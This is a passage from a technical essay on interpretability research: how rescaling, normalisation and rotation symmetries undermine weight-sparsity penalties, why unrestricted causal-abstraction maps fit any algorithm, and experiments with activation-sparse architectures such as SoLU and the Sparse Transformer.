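| 8 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 0.84 |

The strong chain's L2 penalty is 256 times the weak chain's with one layer, but only twice as large with eight. As L grows, the penalty per layer approaches 1 for every nonzero chain and stays at zero for a chain with b = 0. In a network made of separate chains, the per-layer value of both penalties therefore approaches the number of paths that carry any signal. This changes what the penalties measure, arguably for the better, since a reader cares more about the number of paths than about their strength.

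In an ordinary network the paths share weights, which changes what the L2 penalty counts. Consider a deep linear network, which has L layers but no ReLU, and let B be the product of its weight matrices. Among all weights that produce B, the lowest squared L2 norm is L·Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L), where the σᵢ are the singular values of B, which give the strength with which B transmits each of a set of perpendicular input directions. Ongie and Parhi call this Schatten-(2/L) regularisation. As L grows, the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of B.

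Two networks each have inputs x₁ and x₂ and two outputs. The first copies each input to its own output, so its singular values are 1 and 1. The second sends x₁ + x₂ to both outputs, so its singular values are 2 and 0. The penalties for the first and second networks are 2 and 4 at depth 1, 4 and 4 at depth 2, and 8 and about 5.66 at depth 4. The second network has the lower penalty at depth 4 because x₁ + x₂ fits through a single neuron in each hidden layer. Whether that makes the network easier to understand depends on whether x₁ + x₂ means anything to the reader.

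*ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) studies a ReLU layer with extra linear layers in front of it, where the penalty on the inner weights again becomes a sum of powers of singular values. This penalty is lower for functions that respond to only a few directions in the input, though each direction may mix every input variable. With a single input variable, there is only one direction, and *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) proves that the penalty at depth L is the two-layer penalty raised to the power 2/L. The extra layers therefore do not change which functions have a lower penalty.

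Depth also removes the convexity that fixed the meaning of the lasso. Ongie and Parhi prove this for ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs. A linear network of depth 4 shows why. A network that outputs only x₁ has a penalty of 4, as does one that outputs only x₂. The average of these two functions outputs half of each input and has a penalty of 4 · 2 · √½, or about 5.66. The set of functions with a penalty of at most 4 is therefore not convex, so adding a penalty and imposing a hard constraint may no longer produce the same networks.

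### Path norms

A measure can avoid the rescaling problem altogether if it uses only products that rescaling leaves alone. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, list every path from an input to an output and multiply the weights along it. The path norm is the norm of the resulting list. Consider this small network:

h₁ = ReLU(0.5x₁ − 2.5x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁)

output = 2h₁ + h₂

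The network's three nonzero paths have weight products 1, −5 and 3, so its L1 path norm is 9. Rescaling h₁ multiplies one weight in each path through h₁ by c and divides another by c, so the products stay the same.

The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) put it at around 10⁵³ for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, in *Path-conditioned training*. Instead of listing the paths, we can replace every weight with its absolute value, set every input to 1, and run the network once. Here h₁ and h₂ both become 3, and the output is 9. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) timed this calculation for ResNet18 at 15 milliseconds on one graphics processor in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*.

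The L1 path norm is also the representation cost of another penalty among rescaled versions of a network. This penalty is found by summing the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, then raising the largest sum in the network to the power of the depth. Neyshabur and colleagues show that the lowest value it can reach through rescaling equals the L1 path norm. In the example, the sums for h₁, h₂ and the output are all 3, so the penalty is 3² = 9, the same as the path norm.

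Gonon and colleagues use path products to limit how much a network's outputs can change when its weights change. If no weight changes sign, the outputs change by at most the L1 distance between the old and new lists of path products, times the larger of 1 and the largest input size. For inputs between −1 and 1, deleting the weight 0.5 changes the output by at most 1, because it lowers the path norm from 9 to 8. Deleting the weight 3 instead changes the output by at most 3.

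A rule that deletes the smallest weight would pick 0.5, which is the right choice here. But if h₂ is rescaled so that its incoming weight is 0.3 and its outgoing weight is 10, the network computes the same function, yet the rule now deletes 0.3 and does three times the damage. Any method that creates sparsity by removing small weights therefore depends on how the network is scaled, even though weights already set to zero stay zero under rescaling.

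A low path norm does not make a network readable, because the network can still have a very large number of weak paths, all of which a reader would have to inspect. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues, 2017) considers the path norm as a possible explanation for why large networks predict well on new data. On a handwritten-digit task, 32 hidden neurons were enough to fit every training example, but test error kept falling as the network grew, so something other than the number of neurons had to be limiting overfitting. The method of Gonon and colleagues leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so it does not apply directly to current language models.

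### Scale still affects training

Two networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after a single step of gradient descent. The slope of the output with respect to a neuron's incoming weight is proportional to its outgoing weight, and vice versa. Suppose the neuron's input is 1, its offset is 0, and the learning rate times the slope of the loss is 0.1. If both weights are 2, each falls by 0.2 and their product drops from 4 to 3.24. If the incoming weight is 8 and the outgoing weight is 0.5, the incoming weight falls by 0.05 and the outgoing weight falls by 0.8, to −0.3, so their product drops from 4 to about −2.4.

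Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. They picked a neuron at random 2,000 times, each time multiplying its incoming weights by a large random factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. The networks computed the same functions as before, but ordinary gradient descent did much worse on them, often with errors too large to fit on the charts. Path-SGD, which measures each step by its effect on the path products, trained identically from both starting points.

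Lebeurrier and colleagues recently used the same freedom to speed up training. They rescale the initial weights so that gradient descent moves the path products more directly towards a lower loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their networks reached the accuracy of ordinary ones in 1.5 times fewer epochs. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, find that a method for estimating the uncertainty of a network's predictions gives different results for rescaled copies of the same network, partly because its formula contains an L2 norm. They correct this by bringing every network to a standard balance of incoming and outgoing weights before applying the formula.

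Weight decay moves a network towards balance, where w² = v². With very small steps and no penalty, w² and v² change at the same rate, so the difference w² − v² stays constant. Adding the penalty λ(w² + v²) makes that difference shrink exponentially, at a rate of 4λ. Training can therefore find the lower-penalty version of a neuron, whereas it cannot find many of the networks that existence proofs describe.

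### Normalised weights: an L2 penalty with nothing to hold on to

A penalty on both sides of a ReLU neuron has a floor, because whatever the incoming weights lose, the outgoing weights gain. Normalisation removes the floor. Suppose a layer's outputs on some input are 2, 2, 6 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so normalisation turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1. If every weight in the layer is half as large, the outputs are 1, 1, 3 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and normalisation gives the same result. For every positive c,

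f(cW) = f(W), while ‖cW‖² = c²‖W‖²

Multiplying the weights by c = 0.001 makes their squared L2 norm a million times smaller, and the network still computes the same function. The representation cost is therefore zero for every function, and van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concludes that the penalty has no regularising effect. The penalty strength λ does not affect the best achievable loss.

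The penalty does affect training, because shrinking the weights raises the effective learning rate. Differentiating f(cW) = f(W) shows that the gradient at cW is 1/c times the gradient at W, a lemma that Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) also use in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, and the larger step acts on weights of half the length, so it changes their direction four times as much. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the effective learning rate is η/‖W‖².

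Rescaling W does not change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to W and each gradient step makes W slightly longer. Weight decay shortens W, and its norm settles where the two effects balance. In van Laarhoven's simplified model of training, this norm is roughly (η/λ)^(1/4), and dividing η by its square gives an effective learning rate of about √(ηλ). Without the penalty, the weights keep growing and learning slows towards a halt, which explains why weight decay still helps such networks.

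His experiments on CIFAR-10 support this account. In a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalisation, settings with the same effective learning rate gave roughly the same test error. When he reset the weights to length one after every update, the effect of λ almost disappeared, except when λ was very large. The optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight, removed only part of the dependence on weight size.

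A penalty that a network can lower without changing its outputs can still make training unstable. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with batch normalisation and weight decay on 1,000 photographs, using all of them at every step. The classifier repeatedly reached 100% accuracy on them but could not stay there, because once the loss was low, the penalty kept shrinking the weights until the next steps were too large.

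An L1 penalty before a normalisation layer can fall towards zero in the same way, but it also changes the direction of W during training. An L2 penalty shrinks all weights by the same fraction, which leaves the direction unchanged. An L1 penalty shrinks every nonzero weight by the same amount, so small weights lose a larger fraction of their size. Fixing the L2 norm of W makes the L1 penalty meaningful again, while an L2 penalty becomes constant. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an L2 norm of about 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and about 1.41.

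### Which weights of a transformer this covers

Van Laarhoven studied image classifiers, and he notes that layer normalisation cancels a change of scale only when it applies to the layer's whole weight matrix. In a transformer the answer depends on where the normalisation layers sit. In the common pre-norm layout, each attention or feed-forward block normalises a copy of the residual stream, reads that copy, and adds its result to the original stream. Each normalisation layer also multiplies every entry by a learned number, its gain. The same algebra then applies to three sets of weights:

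- Weights that write to the residual stream, which are the token embeddings and the output matrices and offsets of every block. Multiplying all of them by c multiplies the whole stream by c, and the next normalisation layer cancels it. Multiplying just one of them changes its share of the sum, so the outputs change.
- Matrices that read the normalised stream, which are the query, key and value matrices, the first matrices of each feed-forward block and the final matrix that scores the vocabulary. Multiplying them by c has no effect on the outputs if the gains just before them (and any offsets there) shrink or grow by the opposite factor.
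- Matrices with a normalisation layer of their own. Some models normalise queries and keys, or normalise a block's result before adding it to the stream. A change of scale in the matrix that feeds such a layer cancels without any help from other weights.

Developers often leave the gains out of weight decay. The L2 penalties on all the matrices in a pre-norm transformer can then fall towards zero together without changing the outputs, so the penalty doesn't constrain what the model computes. If the penalty includes the gains, shrinking a reading matrix means growing its gain, as with the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron, and that part of the penalty can no longer fall towards zero. In practice, normalisation layers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails once the residual stream becomes extremely small.

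When these models use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the rescaling symmetry of single neurons is not exact, because GELU does not satisfy GELU(cz) = c·GELU(z). But many feed-forward blocks multiply the output of a nonlinear branch by that of a linear one. The linear branch scales exactly, so multiplying a neuron's weights in that branch by a nonzero constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged.

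### The sparse autoencoder's loophole

The loophole in a sparse autoencoder without fixed column lengths is the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU neuron, with one difference that makes the L1 penalty vacuous. For feature i, multiply its row of the encoder and its offset by c, and divide its decoder column dᵢ by c:

fᵢ → c·fᵢ and dᵢ → dᵢ/c, so fᵢdᵢ → fᵢdᵢ

A weight penalty applies to the weights on both sides of the neuron, but this one applies only to fᵢ. Suppose a feature has value 6 and a decoder column of length 1. Setting c = 0.01 changes the value to 0.06 and the column's length to 100, which lowers the feature's penalty by 99%. A smaller c would lower it further.

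*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) closes this loophole by fixing the column lengths at one, so that fᵢ equals the size of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction. Penalising fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ would work too, because rescaling does not change that product. Another option is a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest feature values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so rescaling cannot raise L0, the number of active features, above K.

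Fixing the column lengths does not prevent the lasso's shrinkage, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ordinary sparse autoencoders systematically underestimate feature values. Their gated version uses one calculation to decide which features are active and another to set their values, and applies the penalty only to the first. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, it removed the underestimation and needed about half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality. Blinded raters judged 342 features from two of the models. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), the gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (interval 0 to 0.26). The gated version therefore greatly improved what the penalty measures, but raters found its features little or no easier to interpret.

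### Exact zeros and the choice of basis

Rescaling by a positive factor c never creates or removes an exact zero, so the L0 norm of the weights and the list of missing connections stay the same. The same activations also stay at zero, since ReLU(cz) is zero exactly when ReLU(z) is. But rescaling can change how many weights fall below a small threshold. If a neuron has an incoming weight of 0.005 and an outgoing weight of 2, a count of weights below 0.01 includes the first. Rescaling by 10 turns them into 0.05 and 0.2, and the count then includes neither. The graph-cut measure of modularity can also change under rescaling, because it uses the sizes of weights.

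Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged. It moves the zeros in the weight matrices but doesn't change how many there are, and each neuron stays connected to the same neurons.

Rotations are different. Let Q be a rotation of the residual stream, so that QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by Q, and make everything that reads from it apply Qᵀ first:

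W_write → Q·W_write

W_read → W_read·Qᵀ

Each block then receives QᵀQx = x, as before. Rotating a sum of vectors gives the same result as summing the rotated vectors, so the running sum is rotated too. A normalisation layer that only divides by the typical size of the entries is unaffected by the rotation once its gains are merged into the matrices that follow. If the layer also subtracts the mean, the weights before it must be adjusted so that the mean is already zero. Neurons inside a feed-forward block cannot be rotated this way, because ReLU acts on each entry separately.

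Suppose one neuron writes (1, 0) to a two-number stream and a later neuron reads from it with weights (0, 1). The zeros make it obvious that the first neuron has no effect on the second. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron still has no effect, because the products −0.5 and 0.5 cancel, but seeing this now requires arithmetic on four nonzero weights. The L2 norm of each list is still 1, but the L1 norm has risen from 1 to 1.41 and the L0 norm from 1 to 2. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a typical rotation turns a list with one nonzero weight into a list with 4,096.

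Applying the rotation in reverse lowers L0 without changing the outputs, but L0 still passes the equal-output test because the reader has less to inspect. Sparsity therefore selects a basis, meaning a set of axes for describing the residual stream. Plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to another, since it treats all rotated versions alike. (Adam does depend on the axes, because it adjusts each weight's step separately.)

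The selected basis can carry information because most networks have no basis in which they are sparse. A rotation of d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable numbers, so as a rough count it can set about that many weights to zero. For example, it can always zero every entry below the diagonal of one square matrix, but that leaves it little freedom to zero anything else. A transformer with the shape of GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers and about 85 million weights in its blocks. Rotating the stream can create roughly 295,000 zeros, or 0.35% of those weights. Similar freedom inside the attention heads could add about 1.4%. If 99% of the weights are zero in some basis, the choice of basis cannot explain it, and the network must have an unusual structure. Transformers trained with a limit on L0 acquire such a structure.

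A sparse basis shows that a network has structure to find, although its axes may not correspond to anything a person can name. The scale of the weights provides no comparable evidence. Any ReLU network can have its neurons balanced, however tangled it is, so a reader learns nothing about how a network works from knowing that it is balanced.

The table shows how each measure of the weights responds to changes that leave the outputs the same.

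| Measure | Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Scaling weights before normalisation | Permuting neurons | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | changes, with a floor | can fall towards zero | unchanged | changes |
| L2 | changes, with a floor | can fall towards zero | unchanged | unchanged |
| Path norm | unchanged | can fall towards zero, unless the weights absorb the normaliser | unchanged | changes |
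| L0 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

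## Proofs that a flexible enough mapping fits any structure

A penalty on weights can lose its meaning because many sets of weights compute the same function. Other constraints can lose theirs even when the weights are fixed. These require a network to correspond to a simple structure, such as a short algorithm or a list of independent factors, under a mapping the researcher chooses. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, it can supply the structure by itself, and almost any network will satisfy the constraint.

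### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply it to a task in which a language model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the answer is Juana. Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name.

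An alignment map φ connects the network to the algorithm. It turns a layer's activations h into a list φ(h) of the same length, and one part of this list stands for the algorithm's variable. The map must be invertible, so that an edited list can be turned back into activations. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base text and a source text, and apply φ to both sets of activations.
2. In the base list, replace the part that stands for the variable with the same part of the source list.
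3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the edited list and run the rest of the network.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

Suppose the base text is the one about the mango and the source text names the giver first. The swap changes the algorithm's answer from Juana to Kristi, so the network's answer should change too. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. Researchers usually find the map φ by gradient descent, adjusting it to raise this agreement while keeping the network fixed.

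### Why an unrestricted map always exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it without a tie.
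- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds with probability one for a randomly initialised transformer, if its weights are real numbers of unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory for a language model with a large vocabulary, although earlier work suggests that in practice models can still produce every token.

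The proof builds a lookup table. In a simple case, the layer has two neurons, the algorithm has one variable, and the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The map φ sends the activations for input n to the pair (n, n), whose first entry stands for the variable. That entry identifies the input, so it also determines the variable's value. Swapping the variable from input 7 into input 3 gives (7, 3), a pair that no ordinary input produces. This pair identifies both inputs, so it determines the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. Because φ⁻¹ is not yet defined at (7, 3), we can map that pair to any unused activation vector that makes the network give the same answer. There are always enough such vectors, because when one answer scores clearly above the rest, a small change in the activations leaves it on top, so each answer has a whole region of vectors that produce it. The full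 proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and have some way of producing each answer. Unrestricted causal abstraction fails the any-model test. A linear explanation whose coefficients may depend freely on the input also fails, because it can represent any function.

### What trained maps found

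The proof does not show that gradient descent would find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained rotations as linear maps and invertible neural networks as non-linear maps.

Their clearest test used networks whose algorithms they knew. Each input contains three pairs of items, and a, b and c record whether the items in each pair match. The correct answer is "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is logically equivalent to "b and (a or c)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained two small networks, each to use a different formula in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps matched each network perfectly to its own formula but scored only about 75% and 65% on the other formula. With non-linear maps this difference almost disappeared, so the score no longer showed which algorithm a network used.

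The non-linear maps also fitted untrained networks. They reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. On the recipient task, they reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia language models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even after full training, only the two larger models learn this task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. During training, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

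The theorem does not cover these random networks because they violate its fifth assumption. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the network gives its usual wrong answer. But the score counts only runs with a swap, where the map can compensate for what the network lacks.

Non-linear maps did not fit everything in practice. One algorithm for a different task begins by copying the first item in the input, and every kind of map scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 swaps fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million swaps it never fitted more than 55%. The map was probably too small to hold the lookup table for the larger set.

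### Independent factors have the same problem

Photographs of objects may differ in a few underlying factors, such as the object's size and the brightness of the light. A disentangled model stores each factor in its own variable. When the factors are unlabelled, researchers often penalize statistical dependence between the variables, hoping that independent variables will be the true factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that this cannot work without further assumptions about the model or the data.

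Suppose size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new variables have the same density and are also independent. A model that stores u₁ and u₂ can generate the same photographs by first converting them back to z₁ and z₂. The two models fit the data equally well and have the same penalty, but changing u₁ alone changes both size and brightness. More data cannot distinguish the models, because they make identical predictions.

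The proof extends this to other continuous distributions by converting each variable to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back. For example, if both variables are uniform between 0 and 1, the values (0.5, 0.84) become (0, 1) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.71, −0.71) after rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.24). The new variables are again uniform and independent, but each mixes the two original factors.

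Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels.

### Restricting the map

The most direct remedy is to allow only simple maps, but each restriction assumes something about how networks store information.

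| Allowed map | Where the network must store a variable |
|---|---|
| Choice of neurons | in neurons of its own |
| Rotation | along directions perpendicular to those of other variables |
| Invertible linear map | along directions that need not be perpendicular |
| Any invertible map | anywhere, in any form |

If the assumption is wrong, the test can miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. They know of no principled way to choose a map flexible enough for such cases but not so flexible that it fits everything, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

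Linear maps can also find structure that is not there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. It is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Call its value g, and let n be the model's value along a direction that controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive and singular when it is negative. Consider two sentences with singular subjects, "the man" with g = −1 and n = −0.5, and "the woman" with g = 1 and n = −0.5. A 45-degree rotation replaces g and n with

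u = (n + g)/√2 and w = (n − g)/√2

For "the man", u is −1.06 and w is 0.35. For "the woman", u is 0.35. If we give "the man" the u from "the woman" and convert back with n = (u + w)/√2, n rises to 0.5 and the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb's number, although the gender neuron is not connected to anything. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

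They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and each class of inputs is clustered tightly enough. The map turns the difference between the classes towards the steering direction and stretches it until a swap between classes changes the output. The clustering condition stops swaps within a class from changing the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

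The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such maps made a subject's gender control whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. A more plausible candidate was the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which an earlier benchmark had proposed as a real intermediate variable. 27 + 64 carries a 1 and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded.

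Two checks suggested that this feature was parasitic. First, in the plane the map found, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. The two directions could be aligned for a genuine feature, namely whether the subject is singular or plural in ordinary verb agreement. Second, removing the plane from the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. But models can compensate for missing parts, so the small loss is not conclusive. In a further test, the carry direction could also be made to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying a one never does.

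Researchers disagree about which of these features are false. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions that rely on a direction that does not affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature can also lie partly along such directions. *Parasite Features* requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, but defines "causally unrelated" only informally, so deciding whether a feature is false still takes judgement when the two concepts are connected, as carrying and addition are.

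### Testing on unseen inputs

A mapping that acts as a lookup table fails on inputs it has never seen. In the main recipient experiments, the test sentences were new but their names also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter Pythia model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and a linear map scored reasonably well. This comparison is much better evidence that the trained model contains the variable than the original score, which was perfect for both models.

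The test assumes that a network stores a variable the same way for new inputs as for old ones. It also depends on how new the inputs are, since new sentences with familiar names did not expose the problem. It does not rule out parasite features, because the directions they join can also exist for new inputs. The maps in *Parasite Features* succeeded on held-out test sets.

### Proving that the answer is unique

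Another response is to look for conditions under which only one structure fits. Independent component analysis assumes that the factors are independent, that they are mixed linearly and that at most one is Gaussian. Under these conditions, the data determine the factors up to their order, sign and scale. For example, two independent uniform variables centered at zero fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. At the far right corner of the diamond, the second variable can only be zero, so the rotated variables are no longer independent.

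Proving uniqueness is harder for algorithms, since several algorithms can fit one network and one algorithm can fit several circuits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, without having to identify it. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, after allowing for linear transformations. A score of 0 means a model is always closer to its own variant. A score of 1 means this happens only half the time, so the comparison does not distinguish the models.

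They tested the score on transformers built by hand to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the recipient task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could lower the score too. The method assumes that models with the same algorithm have linearly related activations. It also needs a correct circuit to start from, and a high score does not identify the shared algorithm.

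Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for a property that does not depend on the researcher's choice of coordinates. They treat a transformer's layers as steps in time. At one token, x is the residual stream and u is what attention adds to it. They seek a list of functions Ψ that changes from layer to layer by a fixed linear rule:

Ψ(next x) = A·Ψ(x) + B·u

The matrix A has eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. Changing the coordinates changes the entries of A but not its eigenvalues. For instance, a 45-degree rotation turns the first matrix below into the second, and both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5:

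(0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) → (0.7, 0.2; 0.2, 0.7)

Dhor and Chen prove that, under their conditions, the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M samples, so a hundred times more data cuts the error to a tenth. The main condition is that passing any function in the list through a layer gives a combination of functions already in the list. The usual training objective for sparse autoencoders does not require this, because it covers only one layer at a time. Dhor and Chen see this missing requirement as the underlying reason why different training runs find different features.

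On Qwen3-8B-Base, the error shrank as M to the power −0.506 (± 0.031), close to the predicted −0.5. The estimates also converged on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. But on the recipient task, the directions associated with the eigenvalues predicted the effects of ablations less well than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues can serve as a fingerprint of a model but do not break it into parts that a person can read.

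## Training experiments that limit how many neurons are active

The choice of mapping would matter much less if every neuron responded to a single thing, because a person could then interpret a layer one neuron at a time. Several groups have tried to train such networks by limiting how many neurons are active on each input. If only a few neurons can fire, training cannot spread a feature over hundreds of them, so the feature may end up with its own neuron. Limiting the number doesn't guarantee this, because a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens may respond to five unrelated things that each occur on 0.2% of tokens.

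### A soft limit: the softmax linear unit

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic made an early attempt on language models with up to 50 billion parameters. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the feed-forward blocks with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The factor after xᵢ is the softmax, which gives each neuron a share, and the shares add up to one. A strong neuron therefore reduces the shares of all the others, whereas ReLU and GELU treat each neuron separately. For the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the shares are about (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) and the outputs are about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the strong neurons go from four times the value of the weak ones to about 80 times. A feature on a single neuron keeps most of its size, since (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but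 a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Some of the paper's authors then rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They took 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from a matching ordinary model at each of five model sizes. A rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 text snippets in which the neuron fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. This difference, 25 neurons versus 20, could easily be due to chance. "Softmax Linear Units" suggests that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to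 identify in two minutes.

SoLU by itself made the models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered this loss by adding a normalisation layer directly after it, and they used this version for the ratings. But the extra layer partly undoes the constraint. Compare a feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), with a feature shared by two, (1, 1, 0, 0):

| | One neuron | Two neurons |
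|---|---|---|
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| After normalisation | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first list has about seven times the magnitude of the second, but normalisation gives both a magnitude of 2. The shared feature therefore reaches the rest of the network at full strength, although it appears as only two weak activations before normalisation.

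SoLU is a soft constraint because it shrinks weak activations without setting them to zero. It sharpens the contrast between neurons on a single input, and normalisation preserves that contrast. However, normalisation cancels the softmax denominator, which is the same for every neuron. Replacing SoLU with xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) would therefore give exactly the same outputs, even though the activations before normalisation would be much larger. The small overall size of a shared feature's activations before normalisation fails the equal-output test because it can change without changing the outputs.

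To look for hidden features, one author sorted about a thousand firings of a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak firings, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. Performance also recovered once weak activations could have an effect again, which the paper treats as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

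Raters saw only strong firings recorded before the normalisation layer, so hidden features could not lower the ratings. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation layer but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement. The authors later noted that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest firings, especially when an architecture makes those firings more likely to look clean.

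### A hard limit: the Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set the weak activations to exactly zero. Each feed-forward block computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

where V_in and V_out are the block's incoming and outgoing weights, and TopK keeps the K largest activations. A later normalisation layer has nothing to amplify in a neuron that TopK has switched off.

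The experiment used 35 transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Every model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The models differ in K, the maximum number of neurons that can be active in a block on any token, and in M, a width multiplier that gives each block 256 × M neurons. K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, and M is between 1 and 64. The main model has K = 8 and M = 32, so at most 8 of a block's 8,192 neurons are active on any token.

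GPT-4o-mini was used to score 100 random neurons from a model. It described each neuron based on the texts on which the neuron fired most strongly, then used only that description to judge whether the neuron fired in 20 new texts, half of which activated it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per block | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
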